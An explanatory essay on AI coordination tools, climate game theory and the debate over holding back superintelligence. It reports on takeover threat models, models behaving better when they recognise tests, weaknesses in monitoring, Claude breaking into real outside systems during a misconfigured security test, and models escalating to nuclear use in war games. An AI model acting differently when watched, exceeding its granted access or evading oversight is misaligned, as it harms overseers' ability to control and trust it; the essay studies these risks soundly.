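Verification is worth much more when there are only two rivals. Suppose two blocs can each cut emissions at a cost to themselves of 1.5, and each cut gives both blocs a benefit of 1. If both cut, each gains 0.5, but a bloc that cuts alone loses 0.5. Neither can free-ride on a pact between others, because there are none, and if one withdraws, the other will stop cutting too. In Barrett's model, two countries can always sustain full cooperation as long as each keeps its word, so the remaining obstacle is the fear of secret cheating. Arms control between two great powers resembles this case far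 more than climate change does, and so might an agreement between the two leading states in AI. Coordination tools may therefore help more with preventing war and restraining the AI race than with limiting climate change.

### Forethought's three clusters

Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt set out the broadest programme for building such tools in *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the world might handle the arrival of advanced AI. They call rapid AI progress the greatest driver of existential risk today, but they also think AI applications could help people survive it.

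They group the most promising applications into three clusters. Epistemic applications, such as forecasting systems and automated fact-checkers, help people understand what is coming. Coordination-enabling applications help them agree on what to do about it. Risk-targeted applications deal with a particular danger directly, for example by automating alignment research or screening for attempts to synthesise a pandemic virus.

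Epistemic tools would not enlarge the climate pact, because the ten blocs already know all the costs and benefits. They would help if governments had misjudged them. A government that believed an emissions cut would cost 3, when it would actually cost 0.9, would make the cut as soon as it learned the true figure. But accurate forecasts can also confirm that a government is better off free-riding.

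Risk-targeted tools can change the costs themselves. Forethought's examples concern AI safety, information security and pandemics, but a system that made clean energy very cheap would do the same. If it brought the cost of a cut below 1, it would remove the collective action problem. A smaller reduction in cost could still make the treaty smaller, as the table shows.

### How the coordination tools would work

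Forethought described the coordination tools in more detail in *Design sketches for a more sensible world*, a series that began in February 2026. The fullest account is in Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*. "Defense-favoured" means that the tools should help people protect themselves more than they help anyone do harm.

In automated negotiation, each party has an AI delegate. The delegate reads background documents and questions the people it represents until it can predict which offers they would accept. It then negotiates with the other delegates through a neutral mediating system, which can receive confidential information from each side without passing it on. The mediator searches for deals that everyone would like, and the delegates bring these back for approval or ask for guidance when something important comes up. Vaintrob said in a podcast discussion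 that human negotiators often restrict the number of parties and revise a draft only a few times, because every round takes so much effort. Delegates, she argued, could work through a huge number of drafts and reach better and more complicated agreements.

Ten identical blocs would hardly need automated negotiators, since the best deal is for all of them to cut emissions. But suppose one bloc depends on coal and its cut costs 8. The cut is still worth making because it brings a total benefit of 10, or 1 for each bloc, but the coal bloc would lose 7 by making it. The other nine would gain 9 between them, so any payment between 7 and 9 leaves everyone better off. Automated negotiators could find a suitable payment and divide it among the nine, but each of the nine might still hope that the other eight will pay.

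Before any dispute arises, an automated arbitration system reads the agreement and asks the parties to confirm its interpretation of the terms. If one party later complains, the system collects documents, interviews both sides, considers how different legal and moral viewpoints would settle the matter, and writes a ruling with its reasons. A party that dislikes the ruling can pay a small fee for a deeper automated review or a larger one to involve human auditors, and can finally go to court. If a third party is holding money in escrow until the terms are met, the system can release or withhold it automatically.

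Escrow would fix a defect in the Kyoto Protocol. A country that exceeded its limit was supposed to make up the excess in the next period, plus a 30% penalty. But the next limit needed that country's consent, so it could insist on a generous one and escape the penalty. If each member of the ten-bloc pact deposited 2.5 in advance, an arbitrator could collect the fine without the cheater's consent. However, countries outside the pact would not have to make the deposit, and no higher court can force states to accept a ruling.

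Confidential monitoring would raise the chance of detection from 20% to 80%. Two organisations jointly hire an AI auditor and agree on the questions it will answer. The auditor examines one side's records and asks for anything that seems missing. It then reports to both sides its conclusions, how good its access was, and whether anyone tried to mislead it. The operators then delete the records. Vaintrob's example is a state that wants to prove it is not using its computers for something it has promised not to do, without revealing what it does use them for.

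Forethought considers this technically difficult and says the security needed for high-stakes negotiation is not possible today. There have been some early steps. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with prompts that Google could not see. The partners published their method but no score. A demonstration in 2024 used GPT-2, a small and obsolete language model, in place of a leading one. The companies in these trials were cooperating, but a hostile government could feed the auditor false records, and it is much harder to build a system that withstands such deception.

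Monitoring might still help the climate indirectly, by helping countries tax imports based on the carbon released in making them. Countries that cut emissions worry that their industries will lose business to countries that don't, and such a tax would reduce that worry. Barrett objects that this carbon is hard to calculate, because two identical products from the same country may come from factories with very different sources of power. An AI auditor that could read suppliers' records without exposing them would make the calculation more practical. Forethought lists supply-chain checks among the possible early uses, though its example is ethical sourcing. Barrett also notes that the tax would encourage countries to join a climate treaty but would not end free-riding.

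Better enforcement can also make agreement harder to reach. Fearon showed that when governments expect a deal to last, they have more reason to hold out for good terms, because they will live with those terms for longer. Barrett adds that tougher penalties tempt countries to promise less. A government that expects an AI auditor to catch every breach may refuse to sign anything ambitious. Forethought itself worries more that tools for confidential agreement could also help companies fix prices or a small group plan a coup.

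### Promises that nobody can take back

Negotiation, arbitration and monitoring still let an outsider free-ride, but AI enforcement could prevent this. The pact of all ten blocs fails only because nobody believes that the other nine would let it lapse if one left. If the blocs gave an AI system the power to enforce the clause that ends the pact when a bloc leaves, and could not overrule it, the threat would be believable. Each bloc would then compare 7 with nothing, and all ten would stay. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest that sufficiently robust AI systems could enforce some treaty provisions.

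*Combating climate change with matching-commitment agreements* examines a related scheme, in which each country promises to match a share of the others' cuts. The scheme works if the promises are binding, but if countries can go back on them, emissions return to where they started.

Commitment tools fit the climate problem best, but they are also among the most dangerous tools on the list, and Forethought has good reasons to be wary of them. If a new government pulled out of the ten-bloc pact by mistake or out of spite, the system would stop the other nine from cutting, and each would lose the 6 it could have kept. The tools also make threats as binding as promises, so rivals might race to extort one another by committing themselves to do harm. Humanity might also lock in a decision before it understood the consequences.

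### Getting protective tools first

Forethought's strategy depends on differential development, which means speeding up technologies that lower risk relative to those that raise it. Vaintrob divides the options for AI into four, based on whether people speed something up or slow it down, and whether that thing is an application or a whole way of building AI. She and Cotton-Barratt concentrate on speeding up applications. A small group can do that on its own, while slowing down a dangerous technology usually requires many others to agree.

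They think even a small speed-up could be important, because it might change which of two capabilities arrives first. If AI could help an amateur design a pandemic virus 18 months from now, and a system for catching such attempts would be ready in 20, attackers would have a two-month advantage. If a well-funded team finished the system four months early, it would be ready two months before the danger. These numbers are invented, but when AI is improving quickly, systems built a few months apart can have very different abilities.

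Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest collecting specialised training data, writing tests that developers will try to do well on, building software around existing models, or persuading AI companies to devote computing power to protective research. They expect this to speed up applications that companies already want to sell by only weeks or months, but neglected ones possibly by years. They would like about 30% of the people working on existential risk to focus on this now.

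A protective tool has to be in use, not just finished, before the danger arrives. Forethought expects diplomats to adopt coordination tools more slowly than businesses do, so a negotiation system could be ready years before any government relies on it. The argument for developing protective tools before dangerous capabilities also has little force for climate change, because no single dangerous capability is due to arrive on a particular date, and getting a clean technology four months early mostly saves four months of the emissions it replaces. Advocates of holding superintelligence back raise the more basic question of whether people can develop the protective tools without also advancing the dangerous systems.

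### Why a perfect mediator cannot exist

Even an incorruptible mediator with unlimited computing power would miss some good deals. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved this for a buyer and a seller who each know what an item is worth to themselves but not to the other. If the possible values overlap, no set of rules can guarantee a sale whenever the buyer values the item more, unless an outsider subsidises the deal or one party has to take part at an expected loss.

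Both sides gain by misleading a mediator. Suppose a group of governments wants to pay the owner of a coal plant to close it. Keeping the plant is worth between 0 and 100 to the owner, and closing it is worth between 0 and 100 to the governments, with every value equally likely. Each side names a price, and if the governments' offer is higher than the owner's demand, they settle halfway between the two. If keeping the plant is worth 50 to the owner and closing it is worth 60 to the governments, a price of 55 would suit them both. But the owner does best on average by asking for about 58, and the governments by offering about 48, so the plant stays open.

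Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no other rules would produce a larger average gain in this example. Under these rules, the plant closes only when closure is worth at least 25 more to the governments than the plant is worth to its owner. For it to close whenever the governments value closure more than the owner values the plant, an outsider would have to contribute about 17 per negotiation, which is as much as the two sides would gain on average from perfect bargaining.

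Under the best rules, about 44% of worthwhile closures fail, but these are the ones with the least to gain, so the two sides still get about 84% of the possible benefit. International negotiations probably do much worse than that now, and AI mediators could therefore improve on them a great deal without being perfect.

Forethought concedes that a party will sometimes benefit from misleading the mediator, but replies that designers can aim for a system in which lying is rarely a good idea, gains little, or helps only in circumstances that the parties find hard to recognise. Vaintrob also argues that negotiations go better when they cover more issues, because each side can give way on what matters less to it. Figueroa (2026) offers some support in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*. When two parties each own part of a set that is worth more together, each is a potential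 buyer who may value completing the set more than the other values keeping a single piece, which can make fully efficient trade possible.

The theorem also assumes that an extra sum of money is equally valuable to a party however the deal turns out. Garratt and Pycia (2015) find in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that efficient trade is often possible without that assumption. Myerson and Satterthwaite give another exception, in which each side's value can take only two levels. If the item is worth either 1 or 4 to the seller and either 0 or 3 to the buyer, a fixed price of 2 leads to a trade exactly when the buyer values the item more than the seller does. This exception is of little use in diplomacy, where a government's true limit could lie almost anywhere.

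Confidential monitoring may offer a better way around the problem, because the theorem assumes that nobody can check what the parties report. An AI auditor with access to the coal plant's accounts could estimate what closing the plant would cost. A government's political limits, which may not be written down, would be harder to estimate.

### A single decision-maker

The most ambitious version of the case does away with negotiation. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency could prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it could effectively control major features of its domain. It might be a world government or a superintelligence. In the ten-bloc example, it would order every bloc to cut, and the world would gain the full 70.

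Scott Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) is the most widely read defence of this idea. It describes "multipolar traps", in which competition to maximise one thing rewards whoever sacrifices some other value for it, until everyone has to do the same or lose. Emissions and arms races fit this pattern. Alexander considers an authoritarian state as a way out but concludes that it would probably lose to foreign rivals that did not accept its limits, so the solution has to cover everyone. He hopes for a "Gardener", an entity powerful enough to end the competition and devoted to human values.

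Many people who accept Alexander's account of the problem reject the proposed solution. A singleton, as Bostrom defines it, can defeat every threat to its supremacy, so nobody could replace one that turned out to be cruel or merely mistaken. A permanent tyranny would itself be an existential catastrophe, even if it solved climate change. The ten-bloc example understates this danger because its ruler can only order cuts, while a real singleton could do far worse than share them out unfairly. If a selfish ruler in the example exempted one favoured bloc, that bloc would be left with 9 and the others with 6, and everyone would still be better off than under the pact of four.

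Others think the cure is unnecessary. Nintil's blog reply, *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, argues that Alexander is too pessimistic and that cooperation can prevail if people are, say, 95% selfish rather than completely selfish. That may be true of many traps, but that much concern for others isn't enough for the ten blocs. A bloc that gave the others' gains 5% as much weight as its own would still count cutting alone as a loss of 1.55. The weight would have to exceed 22% before a bloc would cut without an agreement.

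Governments that cannot agree on emissions are unlikely to hand all their power to a common authority, so a singleton is more likely to come from one state or company taking control first. Its rivals would have strong reasons to race it or attack it before it succeeded, so the attempt would itself be a cause of the conflicts a singleton is supposed to end. Forethought's less drastic tools mostly leave governments free to refuse or quit a deal. That freedom protects them from a bad ruler, but it is also why only four of the ten blocs sign.

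## The case for holding superintelligence back

Opponents of Bostrom's plan think building a superintelligence is too dangerous and may be unnecessary. They argue that nobody knows how to keep one under control, that AI already makes some of the other dangers worse, and that much weaker systems can provide most of the protection against them. Someone who doubts that a superintelligence would kill everyone could still oppose building one for this last reason.

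### Why Yudkowsky and Soares want a ban

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* starts from how companies make AI. To make a language model, engineers start with billions of numbers, and an automatic procedure adjusts them until the model's output scores well. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that engineers grow these systems rather than design them, and so understand the procedure much better than the models it produces.

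They expect the procedure to produce systems that pursue goals, because a system that keeps working around obstacles solves more of the hard problems developers set. But those goals may differ from the ones the developers wanted. Their main analogy is with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, and a taste for sweet food helped because sugar supplied energy. People later invented sweeteners that supply almost none, which would have been hard to predict from knowing only what evolution had selected for.

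A superintelligence with such unexpected goals would have uses for the land and energy that people need, and a reason to stop people from building a rival. Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know how it would defeat humanity. They compare the contest to a chess game against a top computer program, in which a human player can't foresee the program's moves but can be sure of losing.

Yudkowsky and Soares want a ban on developing superintelligence, rather than only more safety research, because they think researchers would get only one attempt. Engineers usually learn from accidents. But an AI can be tested safely only while it is too weak to take over, and the first test under real conditions comes once it is strong enough to do so. If the alignment fails then, nobody is left to correct it. They want international monitoring of any collection of chips more powerful than eight of the best from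 2024. They would also outlaw research into more efficient AI and, as a last resort, have governments destroy data centres whose operators defy the rules.

The ban has to be global because if one company stops alone, another may simply take the lead. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, two leading AI companies, resigned in September 2026 and accused both of gambling with people's lives. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon said researchers at these companies see the hazards clearly but carry on because they believe a competitor would move faster if they stopped.

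Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, draws the opposite lesson from the same competition. In a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he argues that a company can raise the whole industry's standards by showing how to build AI responsibly, and that it has far more influence if it stays at the front. But competition can also lower the company's own standards. Nathan Calvin, the critic Amodei was answering, pointed out that Anthropic's latest safety policy had dropped the company's promise to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risk was acceptable. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

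Critics of Yudkowsky and Soares reply that developers have options that evolution lacked. Developers can start a model off on text full of human moral judgement, examine it, test it in invented situations and retrain it when it behaves badly. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that good behaviour by a weak system is poor evidence about a much stronger one. That is a fair warning about tests, but it also weakens their case, because their near-certainty about extinction must then rest largely on the analogy with evolution. The analogy shows that goals can drift away from what training rewarded, but not how far they will drift or that the drift is always fatal. The argument therefore makes extinction a serious possibility, but not nearly certain.

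The case for restraint doesn't require disaster to be nearly certain, though. A superintelligence with a 4% chance of destroying humanity would make human survival less likely, even if it removed the whole 3.5% risk that Ord attributes to pandemics, nuclear war and climate change.

### Low risk now, high risk within a decade

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, is far less pessimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares but still very worried. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), he judged most language models of the time "pretty well aligned" but worried about later ones. The day after Coxon resigned, Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone at more than 10% "within the next decade". He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on course to find one. *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI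 Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that he also considers the present risk low.

Hubinger's 10% is much more alarming than Ord's 1 in 10, because it covers ten years and extinction alone, while Ord's estimate covers a hundred years and every kind of existential catastrophe. Spread evenly, 10% over a decade is slightly more than 1% a year, about ten times the yearly rate that Ord's figure implies and nearly thirty times the background hazard. But a transition risk would not be spread evenly, since the danger would be concentrated around the arrival of very powerful systems. Hubinger's number is also a personal judgement, and people who think AI is dangerous are more likely to choose his line of work.

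Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the company's models were not yet a serious threat. It reasons that the models probably can't do much covertly, that Anthropic is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour, and that monitoring would probably limit the harm from known faults. The company rated the risk from misalignment "low". Its previous rating was "very low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary for security specialists.

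Two limitations that Anthropic lists resemble Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. Models' abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as the models get larger, in which case tests on one generation would be a poor guide to the next. Models might also recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes and behave better because they know they are being tested.

Three researchers at METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but more because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe than because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that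 its methods would have revealed a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made its monitoring look weaker than outsiders would have guessed. The review was fairly light and based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, but removed nothing.

Jurkovic and colleagues' reasoning explains how Hubinger can hold both of his views. If the models are safe mostly because they are weak, the low risk rating will stop being accurate as they get stronger, unless alignment improves at least as quickly. This is better evidence for restraint than the analogy with evolution, because it comes from people who examined real systems and thought the present danger was small.

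Nobody knows how long the rating will last. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) covers AI that speeds up AI research. METR agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* describes the feedback loop that such thresholds are meant to catch, in which AI systems take over most AI research and help build better systems that do it even faster, so abilities improve over a very short time. Safety researchers would then have little time between a system too weak to do much harm and one strong enough to take over.

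Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude, the company's model, broke into outside organisations' computer systems during security tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Claude was doing roughly what the testers had asked, but on real systems, so the incidents are only weak evidence that it has dangerous goals of its own.

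The incidents are stronger evidence of how hard such behavior is to notice. Anthropic found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed some transcripts of tests with internet access, and staff found the fourth incident, from January 2026, only in August, while collecting material for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious. A company that searches this thoroughly will probably catch a model that doesn't try to hide, but a capable model trying to avoid detection would be much harder to catch.

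Security experts interviewed by Hall in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* think the recorded incidents call for tighter oversight, not panic. That is the right response to a misconfigured test, but it is less reassuring about superintelligence, because containment works only while its designers understand its weaknesses better than the contained system does. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that researchers have no settled way to measure whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training made the models safer or just taught them to pass the tests.

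This more moderate evidence supports holding superintelligence back until somebody can show that control works. It supports an unconditional ban only if, as Yudkowsky and Soares suspect, nobody could show this convincingly before it was too late.

### How AI can make the other risks worse

Advocates of restraint point out that AI is already adding to some of the dangers that superintelligence is supposed to remove. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) is an early statement of this view. It borrows Ord's idea of a risk factor, something that may not itself destroy humanity but makes it more likely that something else will, or leaves people less able to respond. A war between great powers is the usual example. The paper traces paths to each of the main dangers from AI that existed at the time or that developers could soon expect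 to build. It deliberately leaves the benefits of AI for others to assess, so it can't show whether AI raises or lowers total risk.

**Engineered pathogens.** In 2022, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen thought AI might help malicious people design a dangerous virus. This was one of their more tentative paths. They called it speculative, and their main evidence was AI's success at predicting protein shapes. Researchers have since measured parts of this path. In December 2025, the AI news publication Transformer reported that the UK's AI Security Institute had found AI making dangerous laboratory work accessible to novices. In the institute's trials, people without expertise were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus with AI as with only the internet.

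Writing a plan is easier than carrying it out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested 153 novices on laboratory tasks that together resemble the steps of making a virus. About 5% of those with AI completed the main sequence, compared with nearly 7% of those with only the internet, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI users did slightly better on most of the individual tasks. So few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect, and the models it used are now more than a year old.

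Amodei says that Anthropic has seen "concerning results" in its own trials and has blocked possible attempts to use its models for bioweapons. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an eleven-month gap in the company's filters against chemical and biological misuse, which Anthropic did not notice at the time. Overall, the evidence is good that AI gives novices useful knowledge, but mixed on whether it gets them through the laboratory work. None of it measures how much AI also helps the people who make vaccines and screen for attacks.

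Nuclear deterrence depends on each side's confidence that enough of its weapons would survive a surprise attack. AI could undermine that confidence by finding hidden missiles in satellite images and other data. Suppose a country has 20 mobile launchers and its rival must destroy all of them to escape retaliation. If the rival has an 80% chance of finding each launcher, it has about a 1% chance of finding them all, but if the chance for each rises to 99%, the chance of finding them all rises to about 82%. This calculation assumes that each launcher is found independently, which is not quite realistic, but it shows how a moderate improvement in detection could ruin a deterrent. The weaker country might respond by keeping its missiles ready to fire at short notice, which would make an accidental war more likely.

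Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe a similar danger from cyberattacks that expose an adversary's secrets. Other researchers worry about leaders relying on AI for advice in a crisis. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had five language models run invented countries in a war game. All five tended to escalate, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne set three newer models against one another in simulated nuclear crises, and at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in nearly every game.

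These experiments measure how models play a game, and a model may treat a game as fiction. No nuclear power has announced that it lets AI decide on a launch. A real leader would also have other advisers and a strong wish to stay alive. AI could plausibly affect the chance of nuclear war, but so far the experimental evidence is only suggestive.

**Conflict between states.** A race to build advanced AI can do damage even if the technology is less valuable than the competitors expect. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that belief in an arms race discourages governments from cooperating, rewards companies that cut corners on safety and takes attention away from other problems. They compare this distraction to that of the COVID-19 pandemic, which some writers blamed for drawing governments' attention away from climate change and nuclear proliferation.

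There is plenty of evidence of the race, but nobody has measured how much it raises the chance of war. Cyber conflict is somewhat better documented, since the Claude incidents show that a model can break into real systems. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen think AI probably favours cyberattackers over defenders, though they call the question disputed and note that AI also helps defenders detect intrusions. The ban could itself lead to the great-power war that both sides of the debate fear, if a government bombed another country's data centre to prevent superintelligence.

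AI can also weaken the public response to slower dangers such as climate change. The algorithms that select social media posts favour whatever holds people's attention, which is often angry or misleading. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that this makes it harder for the public and politicians to agree on what to do about the climate. They cite plenty of research on polarisation and misinformation but no estimate of how much the algorithms have harmed climate policy. Climate politics was also bitterly divided long before these algorithms were common.

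**Concentration of power.** Governments already use AI for surveillance. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen cite a study by Steven Feldstein, which found that the technology was spreading faster and to more countries than experts had realised, including democracies as well as dictatorships. Their evidence about companies is more uneven. They compare the annual revenue of Alphabet, Google's parent, with countries' GDP, and its $183 billion would rank 54th. This exaggerates Alphabet's size, because revenue includes money passed on to suppliers, while GDP counts only value added. A better example is Facebook's decision to restrict Australian news outlets in 2021 during a dispute over a proposed law, although the two sides eventually reached an agreement.

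*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes a more drastic possibility, in which a small group uses AI to seize a country and hold it without much human support. Every ruler so far has needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. A group that controlled AI systems able to do those jobs could rule without their cooperation. This is plausible and the result might be permanent, but there has been no case to study. Governments' use of surveillance shows that they want such tools, but it doesn't show that the tools could keep them in power forever.

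These pathways only partly support a ban on superintelligence alone. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen mainly argue that AI can raise existential risk without being superhuman, so stopping at today's level would leave existing surveillance, misinformation and biological advice in place. A ban would do more about pathogens, because stronger models would probably give attackers more help. It would do little about social media, and it would leave the world without a superintelligence to help undo the damage. Bostrom could therefore accept nearly all of this part of the case, since he already treats such dangers as a reason to keep any pause short.

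### Whether protection needs superintelligence

Bostrom's reply is much less convincing if weaker AI can provide the protection. Two narrow systems suggest that it sometimes can. AlphaFold helps researchers design drugs and vaccines. GraphCast, a weather model from Google DeepMind, produces a ten-day global forecast in under a minute. *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting* (Lam et al., 2023) reports that GraphCast was more accurate than the leading conventional system on 90% of 1,380 measures. Other narrow systems forecast demand on power grids or the output of wind farms. None of these systems could plan a takeover, because each can only turn one kind of data into one kind of prediction.

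Systems like AlphaFold and GraphCast take little computing power to train by current standards. AlphaFold 2 took about 11 days to train on hardware roughly as fast as eight of the best chips of 2024, and GraphCast took about four weeks on slightly faster hardware. That much hardware is close to the threshold at which Yudkowsky and Soares want monitoring to begin, so even their proposed ban could allow this kind of work.

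But a narrow system can still be dangerous if its task is dangerous. As 80,000 Hours points out, an AI that excelled at biotechnology could help people make dangerous pathogens even if it couldn't trade shares or run a business. Keeping systems narrow reduces the risk of losing control of them but does much less to prevent deliberate misuse.

Narrow systems also suit only some problems. AlphaFold could learn from decades of laboratory work on protein structures, and GraphCast from 39 years of weather records. Each performs one fixed task, and researchers can check the results. Most research doesn't meet these conditions. A team developing a new battery has to choose a promising material, work out why an experiment failed and decide what to try next, and it has no archive of thousands of solved examples of its problem.

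General models can now do some of this work. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. The model got the right final answer to 49, at an average cost of less than $3. A typical problem would take a world expert up to about a day. The examiners first marked several of its answers wrong, then found that the errors were in the human solutions. Each problem was well defined, so the test is weak evidence of whether the model can choose which problems are worth solving. Even so, solving 50 different calculations requires flexible reasoning, and it is hard to see how developers could have built a separate specialized system like AlphaFold for each.

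There is an option between narrow tools and superintelligence. GPT-6 Astra is a general model and an ordinary commercial product, far less capable than the systems Yudkowsky and Soares fear. If models like it can do expert research on vaccines and clean energy, humanity could keep using them, build nothing more capable and still gain a great deal.

It would be difficult to keep present models while stopping their successors, because a model that can do research in physics can usually do research on AI too. Calvin's list of complaints about Anthropic, which Mowshowitz reproduces, includes the company's estimate that Claude leads 26% of its AI development work. A government would have to control what people did with present models or limit the computing power available for training. Limits on computing power are easier to enforce, but they would become less effective if the models found ways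 to train better systems on fewer chips. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want to outlaw research into efficiency as well, but such a ban would be much harder to enforce than a limit on the number of chips in a building.

Supporters of superintelligence can also reply that treating ageing, removing carbon from the air cheaply or defending reliably against every engineered virus may take abilities well beyond those of today's models, such as GPT-6 Astra. They could be right, but nobody will know until scientists have used the existing models for longer. If weaker AI can solve a problem more slowly, the delay is a poor reason to take a large risk of extinction. The reply is strongest for dangers that could arrive before the slower work is finished, such as a severe engineered pandemic, and weakest for those like asteroids, where the yearly risk is tiny.

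### Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, thinks developers could build AI that has scientific understanding but doesn't pursue goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI, which would explain and predict the world but not act in it. One part would generate theories that might explain the available data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions. People would use the system to speed up research, including safety research, and to check the behaviour of AI systems that do act.

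The proposal relies on keeping many theories in play instead of trusting the best one. To predict whether an action would cause harm, the system would take the probability of harm under each theory and average the results, giving more weight to theories that fit the data better:

*P*(harm) = Σ *P*(theory | data) × *P*(harm | theory)

Suppose an AI agent proposes releasing a modified microbe that absorbs carbon. Under one theory, which has a weight of 90%, the chance of serious harm is 0.1%. Under another, which has a weight of 10%, it is 30%. The weighted average is about 3.1%. If the safety limit is 1%, Scientist AI blocks the release, whereas a system that used only the theory with the most weight would allow it.

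This would be a great improvement on a confident machine that tells people what they want to hear, but a good predictor is easy to turn into an agent. Somebody could ask it which action is most likely to achieve a goal, carry out the answer and ask again, and a simple program could automate that loop. For this reason, Bengio and colleagues think the design needs rules about who may use it and how. The system could also answer an attacker's questions about viruses unless its operators refused them.

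The predictor might also develop goals that no one intended. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that training on hard problems produces goal-seeking, a machine trained to predict very difficult things should develop some. Bengio proposes training the system to explain its observations and never rewarding it for what happens after it gives an answer. This removes one obvious source of goals, but whether it removes all of them at superhuman levels of ability has to be tested. The 2025 paper offers a research plan rather than a finished system.

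Competition is another obstacle. Customers generally want AI to finish a job, and a company that sells only predictions will lose business to one that sells agents. Scientist AI may therefore have better prospects as a guard on other companies' agents than as a replacement for them. But a guard has to predict the consequences of an agent's actions at least as well as the agent does, so its developers would have to advance as fast as the companies building agents.

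### Whether protective work speeds up AI in general

A similar worry applies to Forethought's plan to get protective tools ready before dangerous capabilities arrive. If protective and dangerous systems use the same chips, methods and underlying models, money spent on protective systems may also make dangerous ones arrive sooner.

Forethought's answer is to speed up particular applications rather than the underlying models. A group that collects data for detecting attempts to make a virus, or builds negotiating software around an existing model, does not make the model more capable. The group does become another customer for an AI company, but a charity's spending would be tiny compared with Anthropic's deals for $500 billion of computing power, which are also on Calvin's list.

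This answer works less well for some of Forethought's other suggestions. Developers who try to do well on a test of a protective skill may also improve the model's general reasoning. Automating alignment research requires a system that can plan experiments on AI models, write the code and interpret the results, and a company could use the same system to make its models more powerful. Such work can still be worth doing if it helps safety much more than it helps everything else, but its supporters have to show that case by case.

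Whether using AI against climate change brings superintelligence closer depends on the tool. Better power grid forecasts do not bring it meaningfully closer, but an AI that could invent a much better battery by itself would need many of the same abilities as one that could invent a better AI.

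## The case that AI does not solve climate change

Many people who work on climate change reject the claim that AI will solve it, whatever they think of the danger from superintelligence. They argue that governments and companies already have most of the technology to cut emissions, but lack the incentive or the political support to use it. If so, more intelligence would not provide the missing incentive or support.

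### Why critics think the obstacle is political

Noah Gordon, a climate policy researcher, makes this case in Jacobin's *Could AI Fix Climate Change?* (2026), a response to Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. Huang had told the journalist Ezra Klein in September that the world would burn a lot more fossil fuel within four or five years, but that it had never been better prepared to move to sustainable energy. He said that anyone who wanted a sustainable future should "lean into AI".

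Huang mentioned solar, nuclear fission, fusion and hydropower, but did not say which would do the job. *黄仁勋最新访谈* (冷眸, 2026), a Chinese account of the interview, adds that he expected AI to speed up investment in sustainable energy in the long run. That could happen without any new invention, because data centre owners need a great deal of electricity and can afford it.

Gordon sees this as an old idea. The economist William Nordhaus became famous for models in which future people are so rich that it isn't worth spending heavily now to spare them climate damage. In 2013 Nordhaus simply assumed a "backstop technology" that could replace all fossil fuels. More recent IPCC models rely on carbon removal growing about a thousandfold in two or three decades, although nobody makes money from it. AI's promoters now propose their own backstops. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has wondered about a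 perfect battery, Anthropic's Dario Amodei hopes for carbon removal and lab-grown meat, and the investor Reid Hoffman thinks AI could help people build fusion power.

Gordon accepts that AI might produce astonishing breakthroughs well before mid-century, and that it would be unreasonable to ask for a full description of something nobody has invented. But he complains that the people building AI ignore the economy in which they build it. Even a well-meaning company may be too afraid of its competitors to slow down, and new technology may not change political relations quickly enough to prevent a climate catastrophe.

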